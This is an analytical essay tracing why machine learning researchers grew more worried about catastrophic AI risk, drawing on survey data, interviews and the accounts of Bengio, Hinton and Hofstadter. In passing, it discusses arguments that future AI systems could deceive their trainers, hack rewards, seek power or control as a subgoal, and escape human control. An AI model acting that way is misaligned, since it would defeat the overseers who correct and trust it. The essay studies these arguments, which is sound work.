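Much of the argument concerned behaviour that nobody had observed in a real system, and many machine learning researchers distrust such claims. Steinhardt addressed that distrust in *More Is Different for AI*, a series of blog posts begun in January 2022. The series distinguishes an engineering approach to safety, based on experience with real systems, from a philosophical approach that relies more on thought experiments about very advanced ones. Steinhardt had started out mostly favouring the engineering approach, and estimated that the typical machine learning researcher had about 0% sympathy for the philosophical one.

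Steinhardt's *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022) draws on a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that changes in quantity can produce unexpected changes in kind. Making machine learning systems larger often gives them abilities that nobody designed. GPT-3, for instance, could pick up new tasks from a few examples, even though its developers had trained it only to predict text.

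A week later, in *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor* (2022), Steinhardt used this point to defend thought experiments as a source of predictions, alongside current systems and comparisons with humans. The reasoning is roughly as follows:

1. Larger systems have repeatedly shown abilities that smaller ones lacked and that nobody intended.
2. Future systems will therefore probably behave in ways that current ones don't.
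3. Experience with current systems is then an incomplete guide to the future.
4. Thought experiments deserve some weight, even though they are less reliable than experiments.

This removes a reason for ignoring all thought experiments, without showing that any particular one is correct. It also explains how arguments and surprising new capabilities could work together. A researcher surprised by GPT-3 might expect human-level AI sooner and also become more willing to believe that a future system could deceive its trainers, even though no current system had done so.

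In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues questioned whether these abilities appear suddenly, since apparent jumps can turn into gradual improvement when performance is measured differently. Ngo and colleagues replied that, as far as they knew, nobody had predicted such abilities. Unpredictability is enough for Steinhardt's argument, because an engineer who can't predict what the next system will do has the same problem whether its abilities grow suddenly or gradually.

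Ngo, one of the main people making the new arguments, seems to have been reacting to new systems as well, even before ChatGPT. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, recorded a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, he described the progress of the previous couple of years as "quite visceral". He said people were struggling to design tests that language models would not pass within a year or so.

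### Better arguments or more familiar ones?

The restatements by Cotra and by Ngo and colleagues clearly fit machine learning practice better than earlier versions of the argument, so a researcher could no longer dismiss it by saying that nobody gives a language model a utility function. The restatements were also clearer about the causes of the problem. Ngo told 80,000 Hours that he had moved away from technical work for a while because he found the problem much less clearly defined than he had expected.

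But the argument's fit with deep learning depended on a prediction that scaling up networks and training them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) would lead to AGI. A sceptic in August 2022 could accept every warning about RLHF and still doubt that it would produce anything powerful enough to matter. The release three months later of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, made the prediction more believable, though nobody had improved the argument.

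The new versions also had better evidence, though more for some steps than for others. Reward hacking had already happened many times, but the case for broad, harmful goals relied on simple games and extrapolation. The conclusion needs every step, so strong evidence for reward hacking can't make up for weak evidence for later steps. Ngo and colleagues described their contribution as mainly conceptual analysis of existing findings.

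Some of the change was a matter of style, most obviously in the work of Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They thought that discussion of existential risk lacked grounding, and borrowed the vocabulary that engineers use for chemical plants and other dangerous systems. Their starting point was a standard formula:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability ÷ ability to cope

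A chemical company can reduce the risk of a leak by using less dangerous chemicals, building far from towns or giving workers protective clothing. If people lost control of a powerful AI, their ability to cope might be zero, and the risk would have no limit. But Hendrycks and Mazeika's formula is notional. Its multiplication signs mean that the factors interact, so nobody can use it to calculate the danger from AI.

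They also measured reliability in nines. A system that succeeds with probability *p* has *k* nines of reliability, where *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*), so a 90% success rate is one nine and 99.99% is four. Each extra nine makes failure ten times less likely, so in a simple model of existential catastrophe, civilisation lasts ten times longer on average.

Their list of eight speculative hazards includes deception, power-seeking, the use of AI as a weapon, and people's growing dependence on machines. The discussion of power-seeking mostly repeats the familiar point that power helps an agent pursue its goals. They argued that severe risks deserve preparation even when they are rare, as the COVID-19 pandemic had shown. They did not argue that catastrophe was likely, and noted that some estimates put its probability over the next century in the single digits of percent.

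A reader could agree with all of this without changing their estimate of conditional risk. In the AI Impacts survey, that reader might ask for more safety research but give the same answer about extinction as before. Familiar language could still make it easier for researchers to act on their concern, because it presents the problem as one they can study with datasets and benchmarks.

In October 2023, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* matched Carlsmith's premises with closely related but not identical claims in the newer vocabulary, including the claim that some AI systems will be aware of whether they are in training or deployment. Their similarity supports Carlsmith's view that the basic case had stayed much the same, while deep learning gave it a more specific mechanism.

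### Dates and readers

The dates limit which texts could have influenced which changes in opinion, beginning with the 2022 AI Impacts survey, which closed on 3 August.

| Text | First posted | Venue | Main intended readers | Could it have influenced the 2022 survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | April 2021 | Open Philanthropy report; preprint in June 2022 | People willing to examine the full argument | Yes |
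| Steinhardt | January 2022 | Personal blog and LessWrong | Machine learning researchers | Yes |
| Hendrycks and Mazeika | June 2022 | Preprint | Empirical and safety researchers | Barely, since it appeared in the month the survey opened |
| Cotra | 18 July 2022 | AI Alignment Forum and the blog Cold Takes | People working on AI or its safety, including sceptics | Only in the last two weeks or so |
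| Ngo and colleagues | 10 August 2022 | Online forums, then a preprint and ICLR 2024 | People familiar with machine learning | No |

All five appeared before ChatGPT, so any of them could have influenced what researchers said in 2023. But three first appeared on blogs or forums, where many readers were already interested in AI risk, and a machine learning researcher who didn't follow those sites could easily have missed them.

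There is little direct evidence of who read them. Ngo and colleagues thank several machine learning researchers for comments, including David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto, and ICLR's reviewers presumably read the paper. In December 2022 David Krueger, a machine learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge, recommended *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* as a concise summary that helped explain "why we don't think it's crazy to talk about AI killing everyone". His "we" suggests that he was already concerned, and he had co-written the keys-and-boxes study of goal misgeneralisation.

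In June 2023 Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher then on OpenAI's board, called Cotra's post the best piece she knew of on why many machine learning people were pessimistic, and told readers they needed only the summary. Yin and Berklich (2024) later presented the paper by Ngo and colleagues in a class at the Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology. Neither Krueger nor Toner said in their recommendations that the text had changed their mind.

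## Summer 2022: concern had risen before ChatGPT

Machine learning researchers had already become more concerned by the time Krueger and Toner recommended the new versions of the argument. Respondents to the second AI Impacts survey supported safety research much more than respondents to the first had in 2016, and they were more pessimistic about where advanced AI would lead. The second survey closed a week before Ngo and colleagues posted their paper and almost four months before ChatGPT came out, so neither could have influenced the answers.

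The 738 replies, some of them partial, came from people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. According to AI Impacts, the 2016 survey had drawn on the same two conferences.

### What changed after 2016

| | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Society should give safety research "more" or "much more" priority | 49% | 68% |
| "Much more" only | 14% | 33% |
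| Chance of an extremely good outcome from HLMI, median | 20% | 10% |
| Chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI, median | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI, mean | 9% | 14% |
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 |
| Year with a 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 |
| Year with a 50% chance of full automation of labor | 2138 | 2164 |

The clearest change was in support for safety research. The share of respondents who wanted society to give it more priority rose from 49% to 68%. Grace (2022) reported 69% in the first results, announced the day after the survey closed. All of the growth came from those who answered "much more", who rose from 14% to 33%, while "more" stayed at 35% and "about the same" fell from 38% to 20%.

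Each respondent saw only some of the questions, so just 167 people answered this one in 2016 and 263 in 2022. With samples that small, chance alone can produce a gap. The standard error of the difference, which measures how large such chance gaps typically are, is

√(0.49 × 0.51 ÷ 167 + 0.68 × 0.32 ÷ 263) ≈ 0.048

or about 5 percentage points. The actual gap of 19 points is about four times as large, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 10 to 28 points. This calculation assumes that both groups were random samples from comparable populations. About four in five of the people contacted did not reply in either year, and the field grew a great deal in between, so the calculation makes chance an unlikely explanation but leaves other explanations open.

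Safety research was also a larger field in 2022 than in 2016, so a researcher with a fixed idea of how much was enough should have been less likely to ask for more. That makes the rise stronger evidence of growing concern, unless respondents thought the rest of AI had grown faster than safety research.

Answers about the long-run effects of HLMI are harder to interpret. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can stay the same for years or jump after a modest shift in opinion. The median chance of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%, but the mean fell only from 27% to 24%. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, while the mean rose from 9% to 14%. Answers at or below the median could account for at most half of that rise, even if all of them had gone from 0% to 5%, so the rest must have come from people who gave larger numbers. In 2022, 48% of respondents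 put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, and 25% put it at zero.

AI Impacts added the first two extinction questions because Grace thought it unclear how bad an "extremely bad" outcome had to be. One covered extinction or a similar loss of power from any advance in AI, and the other covered only cases that arise from people's inability to control AI. The median answers were 5% and 10%, respectively. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, but a different group of about 150 people answered each question. There are no 2016 figures to compare these medians with, but they suggest that many respondents had taken the older question literally and weren't thinking of milder disasters.

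The expected date for HLMI hardly moved. Researchers had put the 50% date 45 years away in 2016 and now put it 37 years away. Grace described this as a timeline about eight years shorter, but six of those years had passed between the surveys. The expected date for full automation of labor moved 26 years later, and Grace and colleagues found that researchers now expected AI to master 15 of 18 tasks later than they had in 2016. The share who said progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their career fell from 67% to 56%.

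If we assume a 50% chance of HLMI by about 2060 in both surveys and use the mean answer for an extremely bad outcome as the conditional risk, the two-factor formula gives a risk by then of 4.5% (0.5 × 0.09) for the 2016 survey and 7% (0.5 × 0.14) for the 2022 survey. The whole increase comes from conditional risk. This is evidence against one version of the capability explanation, in which GPT-3 and PaLM alarmed researchers by making human-level AI seem closer. The systems could still have raised researchers' estimates of conditional risk directly.

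### The same paragraph, six years apart

The 2022 survey showed some respondents the same summary of Russell's argument as in 2016, followed by the same three questions.

| Answer | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 11% | 4% |
| Important or very important, or among the most important in the field | 39% | 58% |
| Among the most important in the field | 5% | 21% |
| Harder or much harder than other problems in AI | 33% | 57% |
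| More or much more valuable to work on now than other problems | 8% | 27% |

The wording of the second-highest option may have changed between the surveys. Grace and colleagues print it as "an important problem" in the 2016 results, whereas the 2022 questionnaire has "a very important problem". The 2016 table may just shorten the label. If AI Impacts did strengthen the wording, the change should have made respondents less likely to choose that option, and the true rise would be larger than the figures suggest. The top option had the same label in both years, and its share quadrupled.

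Better wording in the survey cannot explain these results, because the argument was the same. If anything, the paragraph was out of date, because it discussed utility functions, which describe language models poorly. The cause must therefore have been something respondents already knew or believed when they took the survey.

However, they may already have known better arguments. Someone who had read *Human Compatible*, Carlsmith's report or Steinhardt's posts would have understood more of the reasoning behind Russell's few sentences, and could therefore have rated the problem as more important. Researchers who had read nothing about catastrophe could have done the same, since by 2022 many had seen reward hacking, which is the same problem on a small scale. So the comparison tests only whether this statement of the argument improved, not whether researchers had met better ones elsewhere.

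The survey included a second fixed argument, which serves as a rough control. According to this argument, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, progress in AI will speed up further progress, and technology could advance more than ten times faster within five years. The share of respondents who gave this at least an even chance of being broadly correct was 51% in 2016 and 54% in 2022. That share should have risen much more if respondents had simply become readier to agree with dramatic claims about AI, or if GPT-3 had convinced them that runaway progress was likely. Concern about machines pursuing the wrong objective did grow. The control is rough because respondents judged whether this argument was correct, but rated how important the wrong-objective problem was.

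### Some of the rise may predate GPT-3

A survey from September and October 2019, months before GPT-3, helps date the rise between 2016 and 2022. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports that 68% of respondents already wanted AI safety to have more priority. Taken at face value, this result means the entire rise came before GPT-3, PaLM and all the deep-learning restatements.

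The definition of safety research had changed, though. In 2016 and 2022, it meant work aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI, and one example was research on long-term existential risks. The 2019 survey described safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, which few engineers would oppose. Zhang and colleagues warn that this difference may have produced the increase.

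Other answers in the same survey suggest that most respondents were thinking of ordinary failures. When asked which issues companies and governments most needed to manage over the next ten years, they ranked biased criminal justice systems, unsafe autonomous vehicles and failures of critical AI systems near the top. They rated aligning AI with human values as less important than the American public did.

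The question about the long-run effects of HLMI points to a later change. The average outlook that Zhang and colleagues calculated, on a scale from −2 (extremely bad) to 2 (extremely good), was 0.52 in 2016 and 0.59 in 2019. On the same scale, the mean answers for 2022 give

2 × 0.24 + 0.26 − 0.17 − 2 × 0.14 = 0.29

so the average outlook was still positive but had fallen by about half since 2019. The definition of HLMI also differed for most of the 2019 respondents, so the middle figure is less certain than the other two.

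If these figures are right, researchers came to think that AI safety deserved more work before they became more pessimistic about the outcome. Their pessimism grew between late 2019 and mid-2022. That period began with the publication of *Human Compatible* and included GPT-3, Carlsmith's report, Steinhardt's posts and PaLM, so better arguments, more capable systems or both could have caused the change.

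### Did people change their minds, or did the people change?

Newcomers to the field could account for much of the rise. In 2016 the researchers contacted 1,634 authors from the two conferences. In 2022 AI Impacts contacted 4,271, half of a pool of about 8,500, because another survey took the other half. Even if all the 2016 authors had still been publishing at these conferences, they would have made up only about a fifth of the 2022 pool.

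Suppose that this fifth still supported more safety research at the old rate of 49%. The newcomers would then need a rate *x* such that

0.2 × 0.49 + 0.8 × *x* = 0.68

which gives about 73%. That is entirely plausible. A student who entered machine learning in 2018 could have heard of AI safety from the start, as a normal research topic with its own papers and workshops, and never had an earlier opinion to revise.

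The 2019 survey provides weak evidence against this explanation. It included some people who had answered in 2016 and a larger group of more recent conference authors. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in their average outlook on HLMI. But the returning group was small, and the comparison came before the drop in outlook that the explanation would need to account for.

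Worried researchers may also have been more likely to respond. This could explain the whole rise in support for safety research only if supporters were about 2.2 times as likely as everyone else to reply in 2022, assuming the 2016 sample was unbiased. That is a large difference for an invitation that avoided mentioning risk. Still, the survey displayed the logo of MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, and a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Grace (2022) asked whether this had attracted sympathetic people. The survey team replied that they had no good way to tell.

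The best way to tell whether individual researchers changed their minds or the group's membership changed is to ask the same people twice. AI Impacts tried this in 2022 with what it called a matched panel. It contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey and gave them the questions they had answered before. If these earlier respondents had moved from "about the same" to "much more", at least some of the rise would reflect changes of mind. If they had not moved while newcomers gave more worried answers, the turnover explanation would be much stronger.

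AI Impacts does not appear to have published the results. They are missing from the 2025 paper by Grace and colleagues, which covers the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and from the list of surveys and reports in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which is recent enough to include the 2024 survey. The only published panel is from 2019. Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 of the 2016 respondents, received 84 replies and could match 49 of them. That panel ended too early to capture any reaction to GPT-3.

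### Ninety-seven interviews

In February and March 2022, a few months before the survey, the researcher Vael Gates interviewed 97 people in machine learning about advanced AI. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, so they came from much the same population as the survey respondents. The other five were recommended. The interviewees' median age was about 30, and 38 were PhD students.

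Gates put two arguments to them. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates gave the example of an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. The second was essentially Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis.

Of the 95 people who responded to the first argument, 55 accepted it at some point in the conversation and 58 rejected it at some point, so at least 18 did both. Opinion on the second argument was also divided. Many sceptics expected researchers to solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI, or expected testing to catch it before release. Others said that nobody would design an objective that caused such trouble, or pointed out that society already copes with people's conflicting goals. None of these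 replies depends on human-level AI being far away, so a more capable chatbot would not obviously have refuted them.

About three quarters of the interviewees had heard of AI safety, and 41% had heard of AI alignment. Those who had heard of alignment were only somewhat more likely to accept the first argument, and 30 of the 55 who accepted it had not heard of alignment before. This counts against the idea that concern rose mainly because researchers had read the alignment literature. Many seem to have found the basic point reasonable as soon as someone explained it.

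Five or six months later, 51% of those who answered a follow-up said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. The follow-ups took place between about July and September 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so they are evidence that discussing the arguments could influence researchers without it. But a lasting effect on beliefs need not mean more worry, there was no comparison group, and people may have wanted to please their interviewer.

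The interviews didn't test the arguments alone either, because interviewees usually heard about new systems before they heard why such systems might be dangerous. Gates usually introduced highly capable AI by mentioning GPT-3's unexpected ability to translate, write code and do some mathematics, then asking what might happen if progress continued. PaLM also came out between the interviews and the follow-ups. The percentages are approximate because Gates didn't ask everyone every question, and one person categorized most of the answers without a systematic check.

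None of the interviewees in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, committed to a date for advanced AI within 50 years, and fewer than half accepted the first argument. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where misspecified rewards are a familiar problem, were more receptive. If seeing capable language models such as GPT-3 had caused the concern, language researchers should have been among the first to feel it. But the groups were small, and language specialists may have been less surprised by GPT-3 because they had followed the steps that led to it.

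A larger survey of language researchers from the same year found more concern than those interviews suggest. According to Grace and colleagues, Julian Michael and others asked researchers who had published at computational linguistics conferences whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The 327 respondents were about 5% of the target population, and 36% of them agreed. The question covers accidents with weapons or infrastructure as well as loss of control, so the answers show only that a substantial minority in the field most affected by ChatGPT already took the possibility of catastrophe seriously.

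## November 2022 to mid-2023: what researchers said had changed their minds

In 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed language researchers for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* A large majority rejected the idea that bigger versions of existing systems, built with whatever data and computing power could exist this century, would be enough for practically any important task. GPT-4 came out nine months after the survey. Yoshua Bengio thought its developers had probably kept the same basic design and mainly used more computing power, longer training or better data. In the first half of 2023, several prominent researchers said they had been wrong about how soon machines might match people, and some said they now feared a catastrophe.

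### Bengio already knew the argument

Bengio gave the most detailed account, in his August 2023 essay. He had read and evaluated a preprint of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He followed its reasoning about machines that pursue goals their makers never intended, but wrote that he had not absorbed emotionally what it meant for him. He still believed that AI research was good for society on balance and needed only some adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

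He also kept working towards human-level AI. He aimed to give neural networks what psychologists call system 2 abilities, meaning slow, deliberate reasoning, to add to the quick intuition of system 1.

When ChatGPT appeared, Bengio first looked for its failures. He found incoherent answers, which suggested that it was still far from deliberate reasoning. But within a month or two he grew more and more impressed. The best systems had largely mastered language, which he had not expected, and ChatGPT could usually at least appear to reason. GPT-4 was obviously better at reasoning.

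His own research made these results more alarming to him. For over two years he had been developing a new way to train large networks that might close the remaining gap in reasoning. If scaling had already given models intuition, and a method like his could add the missing reasoning, human-level AI might be close. He had thought it was decades to centuries away, but now estimated 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

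In March 2023 he signed an open letter that asked AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. He began to read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent controllable. According to TIME, he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust to his new view of how quickly AI could surpass people.

A change of timeline this large can by itself account for a lot of worry. *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* gives Bengio's earlier range as 20 to 100 years. If both the old range and the new one cover 90% of the probability, with 5% on either side, he gave human-level AI a 5% chance of arriving within 20 years before ChatGPT and a 95% chance afterwards. If the risk of catastrophe given human-level AI stayed the same, the risk of catastrophe within 20 years would be 19 times as high (0.95 ÷ 0.05). Bengio attached no confidence level to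 the older range, so the figure is only illustrative.

In the FAQ he also invited readers to estimate the risk for themselves with a formula:

risk ≈ *P*ᴀ × [1 − (1 − *P*ʙ)(1 − *P*ᴄ)] × (1 − *P*ᴅ)

- *P*ᴀ is the chance that within 10 years people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- *P*ʙ is the chance that somebody will then deliberately give such an AI a catastrophic aim.
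- *P*ᴄ is the chance that somebody will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- *P*ᴅ is the chance that existing defences will protect people anyway.

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the two kinds of dangerous instruction occurs, if they are independent. *P*ᴀ depends on the timeline, and the other factors together make up the conditional risk.

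Bengio's answer to one objection shows how more capable systems can weaken a counterargument. An imaginary sceptic in the FAQ compares working on safety now to trying to write airplane safety rules before the Wright brothers flew. Bengio replied, "I used to think exactly like this," and explained that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had considerably shortened his timeline. He no longer thought it was early to work on safety, though he had no new reason to think that early work would succeed. To explain why a machine that understands people's wishes might still not carry them out, he cited, among other works, *Human Compatible*, the book that had not changed his course in 2019.

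Bengio also learned new things about the danger itself. He realised that people with bad intentions could exploit what language models know about society, and that anyone could redirect a harmless model cheaply, by fine-tuning it or just giving it different instructions. Auto-GPT showed how easily a chatbot could become an agent that pursues goals on the internet. In a radio interview with David Remnick, Bengio said he had signed because of the risk that AI would disrupt democracies in the short term, as well as a possible loss of control in the coming years.

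Bengio also credited an argument that Geoffrey Hinton made in a talk at Cambridge in May 2023. Hinton argued that any machine that worked on the same principles as human intelligence would automatically be superhuman, because computers calculate exactly and exchange information much faster than people. But Bengio had signed the letter in March, so Hinton's talk can only have strengthened a concern he already had.

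There is less evidence that the deep-learning restatements influenced Bengio. In his essay, he thanks fifteen people, including Sören Mindermann, who co-wrote the alignment paper with Ngo, and David Krueger, who had recommended its first version. He doesn't explain what either of them contributed, and he doesn't credit any restatement with changing his mind. If their ideas shaped his view that nobody can control an AI agent, they probably did so during his later reading, after he had revised his timeline.

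### Hinton's joke and his comparison with the brain

Hinton told Lazarus in *The godfather of AI* (2023) that for 49 of his 50 years in the field he had believed brains were better than the machines that imitated them. He had worried about autonomous weapons and fake news, but had "always kind of ignored" the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity.

Hinton spent his last few years at Google trying to make AI more like a brain. According to Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, he wanted to build networks out of special chips. An ordinary neural network stores the strengths of its connections as numbers, which anyone can copy to another computer. In Hinton's design, which he called mortal computing, the strengths would be physical properties of the chip, as they are in a brain. This could cut the power needed from a megawatt to about 30 watts. But nobody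 could copy what one chip had learned onto another, so each machine would have to learn for itself, and its knowledge would be lost when someone took it apart.

The project made him think about what ordinary computers do better. In an interview excerpt collected in the web notes *Geoffrey Hinton*, he gave this research as the reason he changed his mind, because it made him fully realise the advantages of being digital. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, summarised the reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

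1. Thousands of identical copies of a digital network can each learn from different data.
2. The copies can share what they learn by averaging the changes to their connection strengths.
3. Digital computers can also use backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, which works better at large scale than any method yet found for analog hardware.
4. Large digital systems are therefore probably much better than brains at acquiring knowledge, and may soon be much more intelligent than people.

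Suppose that *n* copies start with the same connection strengths *w*, and that copy *i* learns a change Δ*ᵢ* from its own data. Every copy can then switch to

*w* + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) ÷ *n*

and benefit from all the data at once. People can't do this because no two brains have the same connections, so they have to teach each other through language. Bengio's essay puts the rate of spoken language at 39 bits per second. At that rate, reading out a trillion connection strengths of 16 bits each would take about 13,000 years.

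To explain why a more intelligent machine would be dangerous, Hinton relied on an idea very close to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that people will let AI systems set their own subgoals because that makes the systems more effective, and that gaining control is a useful subgoal for almost any purpose. He told Lazarus that a baby who keeps dropping a spoon for its mother to pick up is also trying to get control. He also argued from evolution that if several human-level systems competed, the one that made the most copies of itself would win, and being kind to people might not help it do so.

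Hinton therefore changed his mind partly because of an argument. He seems to have developed the comparison between brains and computers from his own hardware research rather than from the AI safety literature. The comparison is mostly about how capable AI could become, but it can also raise estimates of the conditional risk, because a machine far more intelligent than people would be harder to control than one that only matched them.

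The argument still needed capable systems to be persuasive. Digital networks had always been easy to copy, but that mattered little while they could do little. Two days after The New York Times reported that Hinton had left Google, he told a conference that language models such as GPT-4 have far fewer connections than a human brain but know perhaps a thousand times as much as a person (Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*). Hinton took GPT-4 as evidence that sharing knowledge between copies works.

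Hinton's most dramatic example was PaLM. He had told people for years that it would be a long time before AI could explain why a joke was funny. In early 2023 he made up a joke and asked PaLM to explain it, and it did. He told Lazarus that this shocked him and led him to think that digital intelligence might be a much better form of intelligence that would replace people. He had estimated that AI would surpass people in 30 to 50 years, and he shortened that to between 5 and 20.

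In March 2023, while Geoffrey Hinton still worked at Google, CBS News asked him how likely AI was to wipe out humanity. He answered that it was "not inconceivable", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. He left Google at the end of April and gave a series of interviews in early May. He told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his view on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, as Taylor (2023) reported in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*.

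### Hofstadter's fear, and two other paths

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had long thought that AI would need hundreds of years to come anywhere near the human mind. In mid-2023 he told Kim, in the podcast interview *Doug Hofstadter*, that his most basic beliefs were collapsing. He guessed that AI might eclipse people in five years or in twenty, but said he had no idea.

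Hofstadter named many systems: the chess computer Deep Blue, programs that play Go or translate between languages, and finally ChatGPT and GPT-4. He understood these language models to pass signals through their networks in only one direction, and he would never have expected deep thinking from such a design. But he gave no argument for why people might lose control of AI. He thought AI could conceivably destroy humanity, and he was also upset by the idea that people would become insignificant beside machines they could understand no better than cockroaches understand people.

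His fear was also older than ChatGPT. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and his former doctoral student, reports hearing him tell about twenty Google engineers in May 2014 that he was terrified. He mainly feared then that creativity and emotion would turn out to be easy to mechanise. Language models made his fear much more urgent and perhaps broader.

The Decoder's *"Gödel, Escher, Bach" author Douglas Hofstadter fears AI* (2023) reports that Hofstadter also warned against treating systems with no experience of the world beyond text as perfectly reliable authorities. It is consistent to distrust GPT-4 and expect its successors to overtake people, but anyone who read only the warning would have had little idea how frightened he was.

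Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, knew the same systems but did not share their fears, so seeing ChatGPT was clearly not enough to alarm every expert. He told Rothman that a teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours and any cat can jump across several pieces of furniture, while AI came nowhere near such abilities except in self-driving cars that had needed enormous engineering effort. Because LeCun thought existing systems were far from human ability, his lack of alarm is compatible with the view that concern depends on how close human-level AI seems.

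Of these researchers, Jacob Steinhardt comes closest to having changed his mind because of an argument. His posts from early 2022 relied on Philip Anderson's point that differences in quantity can become differences in kind, but his main evidence was the unexpected abilities of larger systems such as GPT-3.

### What the signers of the pause letter wanted

The letter that Bengio signed asked for a six-month pause. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published it on 22 March 2023, and it collected more than 50,000 signatures in under two months. Many readers took these signatures as a sign that experts feared extinction.

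In *Why They're Worried*, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked some of the signers about their reasons. They emailed the first hundred signers whose addresses were public and nearly all the early signers from MIT. Of the 143 people they contacted, 37 contributed and 21 of those gave interviews. They included retired academics, active AI researchers, law professors and company heads, and all approved how the paper represented their views.

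Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter described. One signer had not read the whole letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University also signed, although he thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong.

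They shared a belief that AI development was moving too fast. They hoped to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public, and some thought the letter would give cautious companies an excuse to slow down. Their worries included misinformation, unhealthy attachment to chatbots, lost jobs, the concentration of power, and the difficulty of understanding and controlling AI.

Some of the AI researchers among them did give reasons that bear on catastrophe. Benjamin Rosman, of the University of the Witwatersrand, said that engineers normally release something, see what goes wrong and revise it, but that with AI people might someday have "only one shot at getting something right". His argument about irreversible mistakes doesn't depend on any theory of how neural networks learn goals. Phillip Isola of MIT, who had spent a year at OpenAI, blamed competition and the incentives it creates.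 Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan said companies feared a winner-take-all contest and didn't trust one another to stop.

These answers suggest that some researchers became more worried because companies were rushing, rather than because of better arguments or more capable systems. When Microsoft put ChatGPT's technology into its search engine, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that a race had begun, and Google responded by speeding up its reviews of new AI products. Seeing this could worry a researcher who had thought AI would be safe if companies developed it carefully. Rushing would raise the conditional risk, because companies would have less time to check that a powerful system is safe.

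Struckman and Kupiec studied why people signed the letter, and a signer can give a good reason for signing without having changed their mind. Their sample was also small, and people with mixed feelings about it may have been especially keen to explain themselves. Even so, the interviews are good evidence that someone could sign the letter while worrying about much less than extinction.

The interviews also raise some doubt about GPT-4's role in the letter. Struckman and Kupiec wrote that the institute had collected signatures from hundreds of experts weeks before it published the letter, but OpenAI had released GPT-4 only eight days before publication. If they are right, some early signers agreed before they could have used GPT-4, although the published letter names it. ChatGPT or the general pace of development would then be more likely to have prompted those signatures.

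### The accounts compared

The table includes Rosman and Isola as signers who gave a reason, although neither described a change of mind. It also includes LeCun as someone who did not become worried.

| Researcher | System named | Argument named | Change in timeline | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Russell on unintended goals; later, Hinton on digital systems | From 20–100 years, or "decades to centuries", to 5–20 years | Russell's book, ChatGPT, GPT-4, the pause letter; Hinton's talk after the letter |
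| Hinton | PaLM and GPT-4 | His own comparison of brains and computers; control as a useful subgoal | From 30–50 years to 5–20 years | Hardware research, PaLM, public warnings |
| Hofstadter | Deep Blue, Go programs, ChatGPT, GPT-4 | No argument about control | From hundreds of years to perhaps 5 or 20 | Chess and Go programs, private alarm by 2014, chatbots, public alarm |
| Steinhardt | GPT-3 | Anderson on quantity and kind | None given in his posts | GPT-3, then the posts, all before ChatGPT |
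| Rosman | None | People may have only one chance to get some AI right | None given | Signed the pause letter; earlier view unknown |
| Isola | None | Competition makes companies move too fast | None given | Signed the pause letter; earlier view unknown |
| LeCun (not worried) | Existing AI in general, as far from human ability | AI still lacks physical intuition | None given | Knew the same systems as Bengio and Hinton |

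Bengio, Hinton and Hofstadter all said that recent language models had changed their minds, and all expected human-level AI much sooner than before. None of them said they had found a step they had missed by reading a new version of the risk argument. The explanation that combines better arguments with more capable systems fits Bengio best, since he had known the argument for about four years and the systems made it seem urgent. It also fits Hinton, but he came up with part of the argument himself.

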